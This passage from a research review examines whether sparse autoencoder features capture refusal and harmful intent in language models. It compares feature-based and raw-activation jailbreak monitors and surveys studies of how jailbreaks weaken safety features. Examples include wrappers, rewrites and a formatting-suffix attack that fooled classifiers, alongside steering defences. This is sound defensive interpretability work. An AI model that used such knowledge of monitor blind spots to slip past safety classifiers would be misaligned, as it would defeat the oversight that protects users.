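The dictionaries trained on ordinary text recovered about three quarters of the refusal direction using all their features, and about a quarter using 64. Kissane and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen, so the three studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest.

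Both metrics have a bias. The top-64 figure is probably too low, because Galichin and colleagues used only features that fire more on harmful prompts. They left out features that mark a request as harmless, one of which was among the top three in each of Kissane and colleagues' SAEs. The figure for all active features is lenient in a different way. The error in the reconstructed refusal direction is

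r − r̂ = mean error on harmful − mean error on harmless

An SAE could make the same large error on every prompt and still get a perfect cosine, because any error shared by both groups cancels out.

Dictionary width probably explains little. Kissane and colleagues' Qwen SAEs and the Gemma 2 2B SAEs in the table above had roughly 30 features per activation dimension. The Gemma dictionaries had about twice as many features in total, and by Templeton and colleagues' rule, they would capture concepts half as common. That may not be enough to capture a concept as rare as a harmful instruction in web text. None of the three studies compared different widths on the same model, and Kissane and colleagues listed the effect of width as an open question.

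Model size doesn't explain the scattering either, at least up to two billion parameters. One of Kissane's co-authors had noticed it in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B before the experiment on Qwen.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, found a better match in a larger model, using SAEs trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They ranked features by how often, rather than how strongly, the features fired on refused prompts. Keeping only the top-ranked refusal features, they matched refusal directions with an average cosine of 0.85 to 0.97. The larger model, the SAEs' training on chat activations or the ranking method could each explain the better match, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

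These comparisons used plain harmful requests, so extending them to jailbreaks is an inference. With a dictionary trained on ordinary text, a classifier that uses all the features could probably recover most of the refusal signal, but a person who reads the ten strongest features on a token probably couldn't. That person might conclude that the model had not represented the request as one to refuse.

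### Refusal has several parts

The comparisons so far have used a single refusal direction as the reference. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests for professional advice, of questions that treat the model as a person, and of requests too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

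Yet pushing a model along almost any of these directions made it refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often, until it refused nearly everything. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. One direction produced reminders that the model isn't human, another short expressions of confusion, and others moral judgements or legal warnings.

The SAE features may explain this. A small core of features was active across all the kinds of refusal, while a larger number, such as those tied to legal disclaimers, were active in only one or a few. Some of the shared features got different labels on different prompts. They seemed to be about harm on one dataset and about things the model can't do on another.

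Removing the safety-related direction also left in place 30 to 50% of the refusals of vague, unsupported or personal requests. So a dictionary could reproduce Arditi and colleagues' direction perfectly and still lack features for other kinds of refusal. This could matter if a jailbreak makes a harmful request look like a vague, unsupported or personal one, which Joad and colleagues didn't test.

Yeo and colleagues instead divided the features into harm features and refusal features. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they looked for the features with the most influence on refusal. They treat the features that appeared in every category, seven in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B, as refusal features, and those specific to some categories as harm features. Forcing the harm features to negative values cut the strength of the refusal features by about half in both models, so recognising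 harm seems to contribute to refusing.

The refusal features had an average cosine of only 0.23 with the refusal direction, which is further evidence that ordinary dictionaries spread that direction across several features. Their labels are also a poor guide to their role in refusal. Several concern caution or approval, as expected, but one in Llama is labelled "references to advertising and promotional content", so a search for "refusal" would miss it. Feature drift would explain such mismatches, since the label would describe what the feature did in ordinary text before fine-tuning changed its role.

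In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that tone makes up much of another refusal direction. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, was refusing to answer factual questions about events after its training data ended. Many refusals opened with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". In an SAE trained on the base model, the features that best matched this direction were for hedging, official language, polite phrasing, apology and the opening phrase. The apology feature fired on 97% of refusals, although the replies contained no apologies.

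Only the feature for the opening phrase had a demonstrated effect. Pushing the model along that feature's direction changed the first word to a refusal opening on all 30 questions it had answered wrongly. But only about a third of the full replies were refusals, because the model often went on to answer anyway. The feature seems to control how a reply begins more than whether the model declines.

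Kazei's SAE explained only 50% of the variance at the last token before the reply, so the list of tone features may be incomplete or partly wrong. Kazei also didn't test whether this direction overlaps with the one for refusing harmful requests. If it does, a dictionary might capture the polite wording of a refusal well but do a poor job of capturing the reason for it.

### A refusal feature in Japanese

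A feature linked to refusal in one language may not be linked to it in another. A small exploratory test on Gemma 2 2B used 200 prompts in plain and jailbreak versions, with machine translations into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. One SAE feature predicted refusal in English (standardised coefficient +0.98) but non-refusal in Japanese (−0.79). Many other features linked to refusal in English had weaker links to it in the other languages, or none.

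This would be a serious problem for a monitor built on English prompts, but the evidence is weak. The dictionary had about 16,000 features, and the English result had a p-value of 0.014. If every feature varied but none was linked to refusal, more than 200 would still reach that p-value by chance. Features picked this way from the English data would usually look weaker in other data even if their meaning were stable.

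Some of the labels may also be wrong. The test kept only the first 30 tokens of each reply, and a Japanese refusal may open with a polite preamble longer than that. The judge could then have counted refusals as compliance, which might reverse the sign of the result. Nobody checked the translations by hand. Still, the result fits the earlier examples of features that change their meaning on French text and computer code, so a larger test with better labels would be worthwhile.

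### What current dictionaries learned from

If training text matters this much, whether a jailbreak study finds clear refusal features could depend on which public dictionary it uses. The main collections differ in both their training text and the version of the model they used.

| Collection | Version of the model | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Base Gemma 2, plus chat for the 9B model | Mostly English pretraining text |
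| Gemma Scope 2 | Base and chat Gemma 3 | Pretraining text, then conversations for the chat versions |
| Qwen-Scope | Base Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, except one chat model | Qwen's own pretraining data |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Chat Qwen3 | Educational web pages |

Much of the research on refusal features relies on the first Gemma Scope, which Lieberum and colleagues trained mainly on base models. Gemma Scope 2 is the best match for work on chats. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that every SAE for a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat model. McDougall and colleagues took the user prompts for this fine-tuning from the public datasets LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Kissane and colleagues also used, and OpenAssistant.

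For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team trained SAEs on seven models, using a chat version only for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The text for all of them came from in-house pretraining data. If that data includes as much conversation as Galichin and colleagues believe earlier Qwen models were trained on, these SAEs may suit chats better than the word "pretraining" suggests. Outsiders can't check, because the data isn't public.

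He, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs on chat models, which they consider closer to how people use Qwen in practice, but used text from FineWeb-Edu, a public set of educational web pages. In Kissane and colleagues' experiment, a chat model with ordinary text was the worse combination.

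Even so, He and colleagues found a feature that promotes refusal. Strengthening it in Qwen3-4B raised refusals of unsafe prompts on one benchmark from 69% to 95%, but also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3% to 52%. A dictionary trained on ordinary text can evidently contain a feature that makes a model refuse, but the experiment didn't test whether that feature activates on the right requests.

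Researchers still haven't tested whether a million features learned from ordinary text concentrate refusal as well as a much smaller dictionary fine-tuned on conversations. They could do so by repeating Kissane and colleagues' count on one of Gemma Scope 2's chat models.

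## Can learned features recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar jailbreaks?

The comparisons with the refusal direction used plain harmful requests, but a monitor also has to recognise harmful requests inside jailbreaks that its developers have never seen. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built detectors of harmful intent from SAE features and from raw activations, trained them on some jailbreaks, and tested them on others. The detectors built from raw activations did better on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected the features to do better, because a detector that uses a few meaningful concepts should have less room to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

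### Holding out jailbreaks

The detectors had to classify prompts by whether the user wanted something harmful, regardless of how the model replied. A prompt counted as harmful even if its jailbreak succeeded.

Smith and colleagues took their harmful training requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They combined some of the harmful requests with one of four jailbreaks (three role-play prompts and an optimised string). They also made harmless prompts that look harmful by including harmful text but asking the model only to count its words, or to skip it when it appeared as an item in a numbered list.

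The off-distribution set drew its prompts from different sources: AdvBench (another set of harmful requests), an internal chat dataset, and a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. It also used two new jailbreaks, and its new harmless disguises asked the model to repeat a text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 off-distribution examples.

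The detectors read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The detector for raw activations was a linear probe, which gives each activation x the score w · x + b, with w and b fitted to the labelled examples. Smith and colleagues scored every detector by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

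The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and just over 0.999 off-distribution. The best single SAE feature did much worse, even on the training set. Groups of roughly 5 to 20 features fitted the training data almost perfectly and also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but their performance dropped more than the linear probe's on the off-distribution set.

The original Gemma Scope SAEs for this model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, so Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on real conversations that included the model's replies. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs on conversations from scratch did about as well. Adding the detectors' harmful prompts to the fine-tuning text made no clear difference, which is surprising if the SAEs' only problem was too few such prompts in their training data, but results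 varied enough between training runs to hide a small benefit.

### A probe on the reconstruction

A detector that uses only a few features can fail because harmful intent is spread over many. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the dictionary leaves the concept out. To test that more directly, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. Since x̂ = Df + c, the score from such a probe is

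v · x̂ + b = f₁(v · d₁) + f₂(v · d₂) + … + constant

where d₁ is the direction of feature 1, and so on. The probe draws on every active feature, so it loses nothing if the dictionary has split harmful intent into dozens of pieces. It can't use the reconstruction error. The table gives the performance lost by probing x̂ instead of x.

| SAE | Training set | Test set of the same kind | Off-distribution set |
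|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the reconstruction kept almost everything the probe needed. On unfamiliar prompts, the loss was 27 times as large for the original SAE and 16 times as large for the fine-tuned one.

The loss points to the reconstruction error because the score from the probe on x has two parts:

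w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

If the second part were the same for every prompt, the reconstruction would rank the prompts as well as the full activation does. It ranked them less well, so the error probably contained information that helps separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Similarly, in the two-dimensional example, a later layer relied on a direction that the reconstruction had lost.

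An AUROC of about 0.95 is still good, and most of the information about harmful intent survived. But the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, and we set the alarm to go off on 1% of harmless prompts. A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 would then catch about 98% of harmful prompts, while one with 0.951 would catch about half. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these percentages only illustrate how much a loss of 0.048 could matter to a monitor.

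The test has two limits. First, Smith and colleagues trained the probe only on reconstructions of familiar prompts. Reconstructions of unfamiliar prompts might have lost the information about harmful intent, or they might still contain it in a different form, for example because other features fire, and the probe would then misread it. Both are coverage gaps, but they need different repairs. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help to tell them apart, because a score near 1.0 would mean that the information was still there. Second, the off-distribution set combines new jailbreaks with new source datasets, and the table has only one figure for the whole set, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the jailbreaks.

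Fine-tuning on chats closed about half the gap for detectors built on features but reduced the loss by only about a fifth. It may mainly have concentrated the signal in fewer features, as in the Qwen experiment on refusal, and recovered little of what was missing from the reconstruction.

A different test of the error, from Anthropic, is harder to interpret. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect prompts about bioweapons. Where the features did worse than raw activations, adding a score computed from the reconstruction error closed the gap, but the error alone classified the prompts about as well as the features did. They suspect this is because the L1 penalty makes features fire too weakly. If a feature fires at 90% of its correct strength, the other 10% stays in the error and points in the same direction,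 so a classifier can scale it up. The error may therefore duplicate information the features already contain. The reconstruction probe avoids this problem because it can also scale up a feature that fires too weakly, so it would lose nothing if that were the only fault.

### Competing explanations

Smith and colleagues suspect several causes. One is that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. What counts as harmful depends partly on the labellers' values, so even a perfect dictionary might not reduce it to a short list of features. But if so, it's odd that a linear probe transferred so well. This explanation also doesn't account for the loss from the reconstruction, which includes every active feature.

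Alternatively, the concept may be simple but the dictionary may represent it badly, because its features are unclean or some of the necessary directions are missing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear example of a feature that is narrower than it seems. The paper compares SAE features with raw activations on 113 classification tasks, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. For eight of the tasks, the test inputs were also changed, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Detectors built on SAE features often did worse on these changed inputs than ordinary probes did.

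One of these tasks was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. It didn't fire on the French phrase, and fired less strongly on translations into other languages than on the English. A feature for harmful requests could likewise fail to fire when a jailbreak translates or rewrites the request, although Kantamneni and colleagues didn't test that.

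Even if a dictionary has suitable features, the usual search may not find them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. At layer 31 of the chat version of Gemma 2, the best features were about 80% accurate on the kind of question used to select them, compared with about 90% for a linear probe. Both methods were erratic on other kinds of question. A few features did well on questions about whether the model would know facts about a named person, but the linear probe did badly.

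At layer 20, the dictionary contained good features for three of the other kinds of question, but the search on the original data had picked different ones. Using more features improved accuracy on the original data, but did no better than the best single feature on the other kinds of question. By analogy, a detector might miss a new jailbreak even though a feature for it exists, because that feature looked unimportant on the old jailbreaks.

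Smith and colleagues' remaining explanation is that the dictionary represents accidental patterns as clearly as it represents harm. In their own data, one of the best features for separating HarmBench from Alpaca responded to question marks, which worked because only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main tests, and doing so probably helped the linear probe too. The features were therefore useful for checking the data, even though they made worse detectors.

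Accidental patterns didn't explain most of the detectors' drop in performance on changed inputs in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment. The researchers had a language model rank eight features by relevance to the task, then dropped the less relevant ones. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on changed inputs by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, much less than the detectors had lost. For the "living room" task, the most relevant feature was the one that failed in French.

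### What a wrapper does to the features

A wrapper can also disturb a detector by changing features that have little to do with harm. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) measured such changes in 27 SAEs for eight language models. Mei and Ma altered 1,000 prompts by adding irrelevant context, adding a formatting wrapper, or making small edits to the punctuation and wording. They looked for features that repeatedly changed in the same direction while the core request stayed the same. In all 27 SAEs, context and wrappers caused larger recurring changes than the small edits did.

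To see whether these changes mattered, Mei and Ma trained linear safety classifiers on the features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,800 harmful and harmless prompts. They then kept the classifiers fixed and changed the prompts. The change in the score is

change in score = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …

where w is a feature's weight in the classifier and δ is the change in its strength. A feature with a weight of only 0.1 that rises by 5 moves the score by 0.5, while one with a weight of 1 that rises by 0.2 moves it by 0.2. So the features with the largest weights aren't necessarily the ones that cause the classifier to fail.

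Mei and Ma took the features that changed most consistently and compared them with others of similar weight. On new variants of the prompts, the consistently changing features moved the score about 11 times as much as the others in Gemma and 17 times as much in Llama. Twenty of the consistently changing features accounted for 43% of the total movement in Gemma and 56% in Llama.

The changes also helped to predict which prompts the classifier would repeatedly get wrong. The original score's distance from the cut-off alone gave an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama. Adding the contributions of the selected features raised these figures to 0.935 and 0.958. The wrappers weren't jailbreaks, and Mei and Ma didn't compare the features with raw activations, so a linear probe on raw activations might be just as easy to disturb. But the result suggests a specific way that an unfamiliar wrapper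 could hide a harmful request from a feature-based detector, even when the harm-related features still fire.

### Where features have the advantage

Features did better in OpenAI's tests on a version of GPT-4o. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tried to detect harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. They used an SAE with 512,000 features, fine-tuned on conversations, and took each feature's highest strength in the text (max-pooling). On most tasks, this beat a probe on the raw activation at the last token.

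Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE features when there isn't enough computing power to run the model again for monitoring. With more computing power, they got better transfer with fewer labelled examples by adding a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, running the model on both, and probing the raw activation at the end. They also tested two changes of input, from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations, for both harassment and violence. In two of the four cases, SAE features transferred worse than the simple raw probe for a given score on familiar data. The features struggled most with the change of language.

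Bricken and colleagues found the opposite for language in their bioweapons test, using an SAE trained with a large amount of extra biology text. When they translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them in base64, the features scored 0.96 AUROC and the raw activations 0.90. This is the most relevant result in favour of SAE features, because some jailbreaks disguise requests in similar ways. But the prompts were synthetic, and on prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better with the larger of the two models.

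The comparison may also have favoured the features, because Bricken and colleagues max-pooled both the features and the raw activations. Max-pooling makes sense for features, which are supposed to stand for separate concepts, but the individual numbers in a raw activation have no such meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, on 60 of their tasks, max-pooled features beat a raw probe at the last token 19.6% of the time. When they added to the comparison a raw probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the features won only 8.7% of the time.

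Bricken and colleagues also used features to find an attack. One feature fired on instructions for formatting academic papers and counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless, because such instructions were common in the harmless training examples. When the researchers added three suffixes of this kind to each of 300 harmful prompts, both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier rated almost all of the prompts harmless. An attempt to find an attack from the raw-activation classifier's largest weights was less successful, producing polite phrases that did not fool either classifier very often.

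*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a practical test with a larger change of input between training and testing. Goodfire wanted to detect names, addresses and other personal data in messages to an AI system run by the Japanese company Rakuten. To protect users' privacy, it trained its detectors on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. Detectors built on SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B kept more of their accuracy than any of the raw-activation probes, including those that learned how much weight to give each token. Rakuten deployed the SAE version.

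A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task found as many items of personal data as the SAE detector under exact matching, and more under partial matching. The features also lost their advantage over raw activations in an English-only test. Goodfire suggests several reasons its results differ from earlier ones, including the larger change of input, the need to label individual tokens and the use of Japanese. Its dictionary also had eight features per activation dimension, compared with around 32 in most earlier work, which may have reduced feature splitting.

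The SAEs' training text may explain part of the disagreement about language. Goodfire's training text included Japanese web pages, while Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs trained on mostly English text. This remains a guess because no experiment has varied only the language of the training text.

Features can also allow a smaller detector. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained monitors for Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters to label the topic of each token in a reply. Monitors that read raw activations had to be several times larger to match those that used SAE features. The topics were seven business subjects, such as law and customer service, which are probably easier to separate than harmful and harmless intent.

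Assogba and colleagues report that features chosen by comparing plain requests with wrapped ones also helped defend against rewritten requests. They were changing the model's behaviour rather than detecting attacks, but some of the features evidently mattered for more than one kind of jailbreak.

### Newer models and whole datasets held out

The closest recent counterpart to the DeepMind study is Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), in which the features did worse than the baseline on one model and better on another. Fomin combined 18 datasets totalling about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model is asked to process, such as an email. Fomin trained detectors on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

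For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe on raw activations scored 0.996 AUROC when its training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was new. A probe on SAE features scored 0.838 on new datasets. The table shows accuracy on some of the new datasets. Every prompt in three of them (AdvBench, HarmBench and the multilingual jailbreaks) was malicious, so accuracy there is the share of prompts that the detector caught.

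| Dataset left out of training | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| WildJailbreak (mostly jailbreaks) | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| Multilingual jailbreaks | 55.8% | 41.9% |
| BIPIA (prompt injections) | 63.1% | 26.1% |

Across all the datasets, the raw probe was 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the features. About 5.3 of those points came from BIPIA, which was the largest dataset and had the widest gap. On WildJailbreak, the features did slightly better. The overall score is therefore weak evidence that features are worse at recognising jailbreaks as such, though the result on multilingual jailbreaks is consistent with the features' other failures across languages.

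On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE features were more accurate overall, at 76.2% against 68.3% for raw activations. The larger model, the newer SAEs (from Gemma Scope 2) or the choice of measure might explain the reversal. Fomin reports an AUROC of 0.920 for Gemma on new datasets, slightly higher than Llama's, so the raw probe may have ranked the prompts well but had a badly placed cut-off between malicious and harmless. On Llama 3.3 70B, the two methods were close, with raw activations ahead by about one or two points.

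Fomin also found signs of the accidental patterns that Smith and colleagues worried about. A simple classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy from SAE features and 86.4% from raw activations at the same layer. When one dataset was left out of the training data, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama, and 44% in Gemma, lost at least half of their weight or changed sign. Yet removing these features hardly changed the results on new datasets, and in Gemma accuracy rose by 0.7 points. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise gained little from removing suspect features, so an SAE's clear representation of accidental patterns is probably not the main reason that detectors fail to transfer.

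None of these later studies repeated the reconstruction probe. That matters because a detector built on features can do badly for reasons unrelated to the reconstruction error, and a good score doesn't show that the reconstruction is complete.

The linear probe's near-perfect score in the DeepMind study also needs qualifying, because its training data included HarmBench. When Fomin trained a similar probe on another model without HarmBench, it caught fewer than half of the HarmBench harmful requests. The practical case for linear probes is still strong. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that they were competitive with fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological and similar weapons. A probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

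But harmless prompts that sound harmful still cause false alarms. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts in an independent set, and a cut-off chosen on one dataset didn't suit another. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a more extreme failure in linear probes that read the outputs of attention heads. They scored about 0.98 AUROC on familiar data but 0.01 to 0.08 on a Japanese set, so they ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round.

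## Do jailbreaks work through the learned features or the unexplained part?

A jailbreak changes a model's activations, and an SAE divides that change into two parts:

change in x = change in x̂ + change in (x − x̂)

A jailbreak works through the learned features if the change it causes in the reconstruction turns a refusal into an answer, and through the unexplained part if the change in the reconstruction error does. The reconstruction probe suggested that the error holds some information about harmful intent, but it didn't test whether attacks change the reply through the error. Most of the evidence for the features comes from jailbreaks in fluent prose, while most of the evidence for the error comes from optimised strings, so the answer may depend on the kind of attack.

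### Successful jailbreaks activate more features

Suresh and colleagues, who found that typos make more features fire, tested whether jailbreaks do the same. They ran 9,938 prompts from the public WildJailbreak dataset on Llama 3.1 8B. Based on the replies, another language model classified 4,571 of the jailbreaks as successful and 5,367 as failed. The researchers then used an SAE with 65,536 features to describe the layer 19 activation at the last token of each prompt.

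Suresh and colleagues picked out the 100 features most correlated with jailbreak success. On average, 10.2 of these fired on a successful jailbreak and 5.3 on a failed one. L0, which counts all active features, was also higher for successful jailbreaks. They conclude that successful jailbreaks are further off-distribution than failed ones, and that the extra concepts distract the model from refusing.

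The gap between 10.2 and 5.3 is partly circular, because the features were chosen for their link with success. Even if no feature had a real link, the best 100 out of 65,536 would fire somewhat more on successful prompts by chance. But with almost 10,000 prompts, a rough calculation puts that chance difference at under two features, and the observed difference is 4.9. So at least some of the features probably are correlated with success.

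It is less clear what the extra features represent. The last token of the prompt comes just before the reply, so some of them may reflect a decision to comply that the model has already made. Others may mark subjects or formats that Llama seldom refuses, such as fiction. Neither would be spurious. L0 doesn't depend on the choice of 100 features, but it could be higher for successful jailbreaks because they are longer or contain more ideas, and the comparison doesn't match prompts for length or content. The number of extra features also predicted the outcome only moderately well. A classifier using that number alone was right about 68% of the time for both successes and failures, compared with 50% for guessing.

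The SAE's training data also matters. This SAE was trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations that improved refusal features in earlier experiments and probably includes some jailbreak attempts. An SAE trained on web pages might represent the same attacks with other features, or leave more of them in the reconstruction error. Suresh and colleagues do not report that error for the jailbreaks, so it may have changed as much as the features did.

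### Training the model to match failed jailbreaks

Stronger evidence would come from changing the features and watching the replies. Suresh and colleagues added a small number of trainable weights to the attention steps before layer 19. They trained these weights to make the features on each successful jailbreak resemble the average features on failed ones, by minimising

‖f(successful jailbreak) − average f(failed jailbreaks)‖²

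On 1,988 prompts kept out of training, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by 0.09%, and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful fell from 3.5% to 3.0%. The model therefore hadn't lost its general knowledge or begun to refuse everything. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a separate classifier that screens prompts, flagged only 48.3% of the same prompts.

The result is impressive as a defence, but it is weaker evidence about how the attacks work. The new weights change the whole activation, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Also, when a jailbreak fails, the model is about to refuse, so training its activations to resemble those on failed jailbreaks may simply teach it to refuse, whichever part of the activation the attack had used. Suresh and colleagues didn't run the obvious comparison, which is to align the raw activations in the same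 way without an SAE.

They did apply the method to a different problem, and the result is a reason for caution. Llama answered questions about passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. Aligning the features with those for clean passages raised exact-match accuracy from 49.5% to 58.3%, but accuracy on the clean passages rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%. Clean passages have no transcription errors, so at least part of the benefit came from something other than correcting them.

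### Extra features or missing ones?

Two other studies suggest that jailbreaks work by weakening features. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied transcoders, which describe what an MLP does in terms of features. A feature fires when its input, which measures how far the activation extends along the feature's encoder direction, exceeds a threshold. Other active features can lower that input. Suppose a safety feature fires above 2, and a harmful request raises its input to 5. If a fictional setting activates story features that together contribute −4, the input falls to 1 and the safety feature stays off.

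In each of five models, Swain and Dutta selected 50 features that fired more on refused requests than on harmless prompts. They then switched the features off one at a time. Depending on the model, this turned at least one refusal into an answer for 78% to 100% of the features. Switching off the most influential feature turned a refusal into an answer in 82.5% of trials.

They then had another language model rewrite refused requests until three chat models complied, and compared the features on the original and rewritten requests. The features they ranked highest lost up to 80% of their strength, while the negative contributions from other features rose two- to fourfold. However, their ranking favours features that are easily suppressed. In Gemma 3 4B, the feature whose removal caused the most compliance instead became 16% stronger during successful jailbreaks.

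To test cause and effect, Swain and Dutta left the prompt alone and multiplied the strength of the suppressing features.

| Change to the suppressing features | Refusals that became answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Doubled | 9% |
| Multiplied by 4 | 18% |
| Multiplied by 8 | 29% |
| Random features multiplied by 8 | 5% |

Suppression can therefore break refusal without any change to the prompt. But at the levels seen in real jailbreaks, two to four times normal, it did so less than a fifth of the time. Weakening the suppressors during a successful jailbreak, or restoring the safety feature, rarely brought refusal back. Swain and Dutta infer that refusal depends on many features at once. The same result would be expected if part of the attack ran through activity that the transcoder doesn't explain, but they didn't test this.

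Assogba and colleagues found a similar weakening when they compared the same tokens of a harmful request with and without a wrapper. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 25 of their top-ranked features were weaker inside the wrapper, and only six fired there. Swain and Dutta also credit Yeo and colleagues with finding earlier that refusal features weaken under jailbreaks.

These results needn't conflict with the extra features that Suresh and colleagues counted, because each study made a different comparison.

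| Study | Tokens examined | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | Successful and failed jailbreaks | More features on successes |
| Swain and Dutta | Average over the prompt | Refused request and successful rewrite | Many safety features weaken |
| Assogba and colleagues | Tokens of the request | Plain request and wrapped request | Top-ranked features weaken |

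The extra features might be the ones that suppress the safety features. Someone could check this by measuring both on the same prompts with the same dictionary.

The labels of the 25 features from Assogba and colleagues include music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java classes, which have no obvious connection with refusal. Some of the 25 may respond to where the request appears in the user's message, as one of Dorrell's features did. A plain request starts near the beginning, while a wrapped one may come after hundreds of words of instructions. Placing harmless requests in the same wrappers would show how many of the features weaken regardless of harm.

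### Steering the features back

Assogba and colleagues used this comparison to build a defence. They combined 808 harmful requests with twelve attacks, six of them wrappers and six rewrites, and set half the requests aside for testing. To choose features, they used the other half with only five of the wrappers, which gave 2,020 pairs of plain and wrapped requests. For each feature, they measured the change in its average strength on the request's tokens between the two versions. They kept the features that changed consistently in one direction and ranked them by the size of the typical change relative to its variation.

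While the model runs, the defence shifts the chosen features back towards their strengths on plain requests. It then decodes the result and adds the original reconstruction error. Because the decoder only adds up directions, the existing features and the error combine to give the original activation, which leaves

x′ = x + α(Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + …)

Here d₁ is the direction of the first chosen feature, Δ₁ is its average shift, and α sets the strength of the intervention. The sum in brackets is the same for every prompt, so the defence adds one fixed vector to the activation. Once Assogba and colleagues have computed this vector, they no longer need to run the SAE.

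They compared this with dense steering, which adds the average difference between raw activations on plain and attacked requests. The table shows safety scores, where 100 means no reply was harmful. The settings limit the loss on knowledge, instruction-following and fluency to ten percentage points each.

| Model | No defence | Feature steering | Dense steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 |
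| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 |

Feature steering had a clear advantage over dense steering on Llama and Qwen, but hardly any on Gemma 2 9B. It also did better against a thirteenth attack, which adapts its prompts to the model's replies. With each loss limited to 25 points, feature steering raised Llama's safety score on that attack from 17.3 to 66.7, while dense steering raised it only to 18.3.

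Feature steering has strong competition as a practical defence. On the twelve main attacks, screening the prompts with OpenAI's moderation service raised the safety scores to between 79 and 84 without changing the models. Assogba and colleagues could raise the scores to about 99 on every model with feature steering, but by then Llama's and Gemma 2 9B's fluency had fallen to zero, and nonsense scores as safe.

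The advantage over dense steering suggests that SAE features help find a useful direction. On Llama, the trade-off between safety and usefulness got worse when Assogba and colleagues chose features by comparing whole prompts instead of their matching tokens, or ranked them only by the size of their average change.

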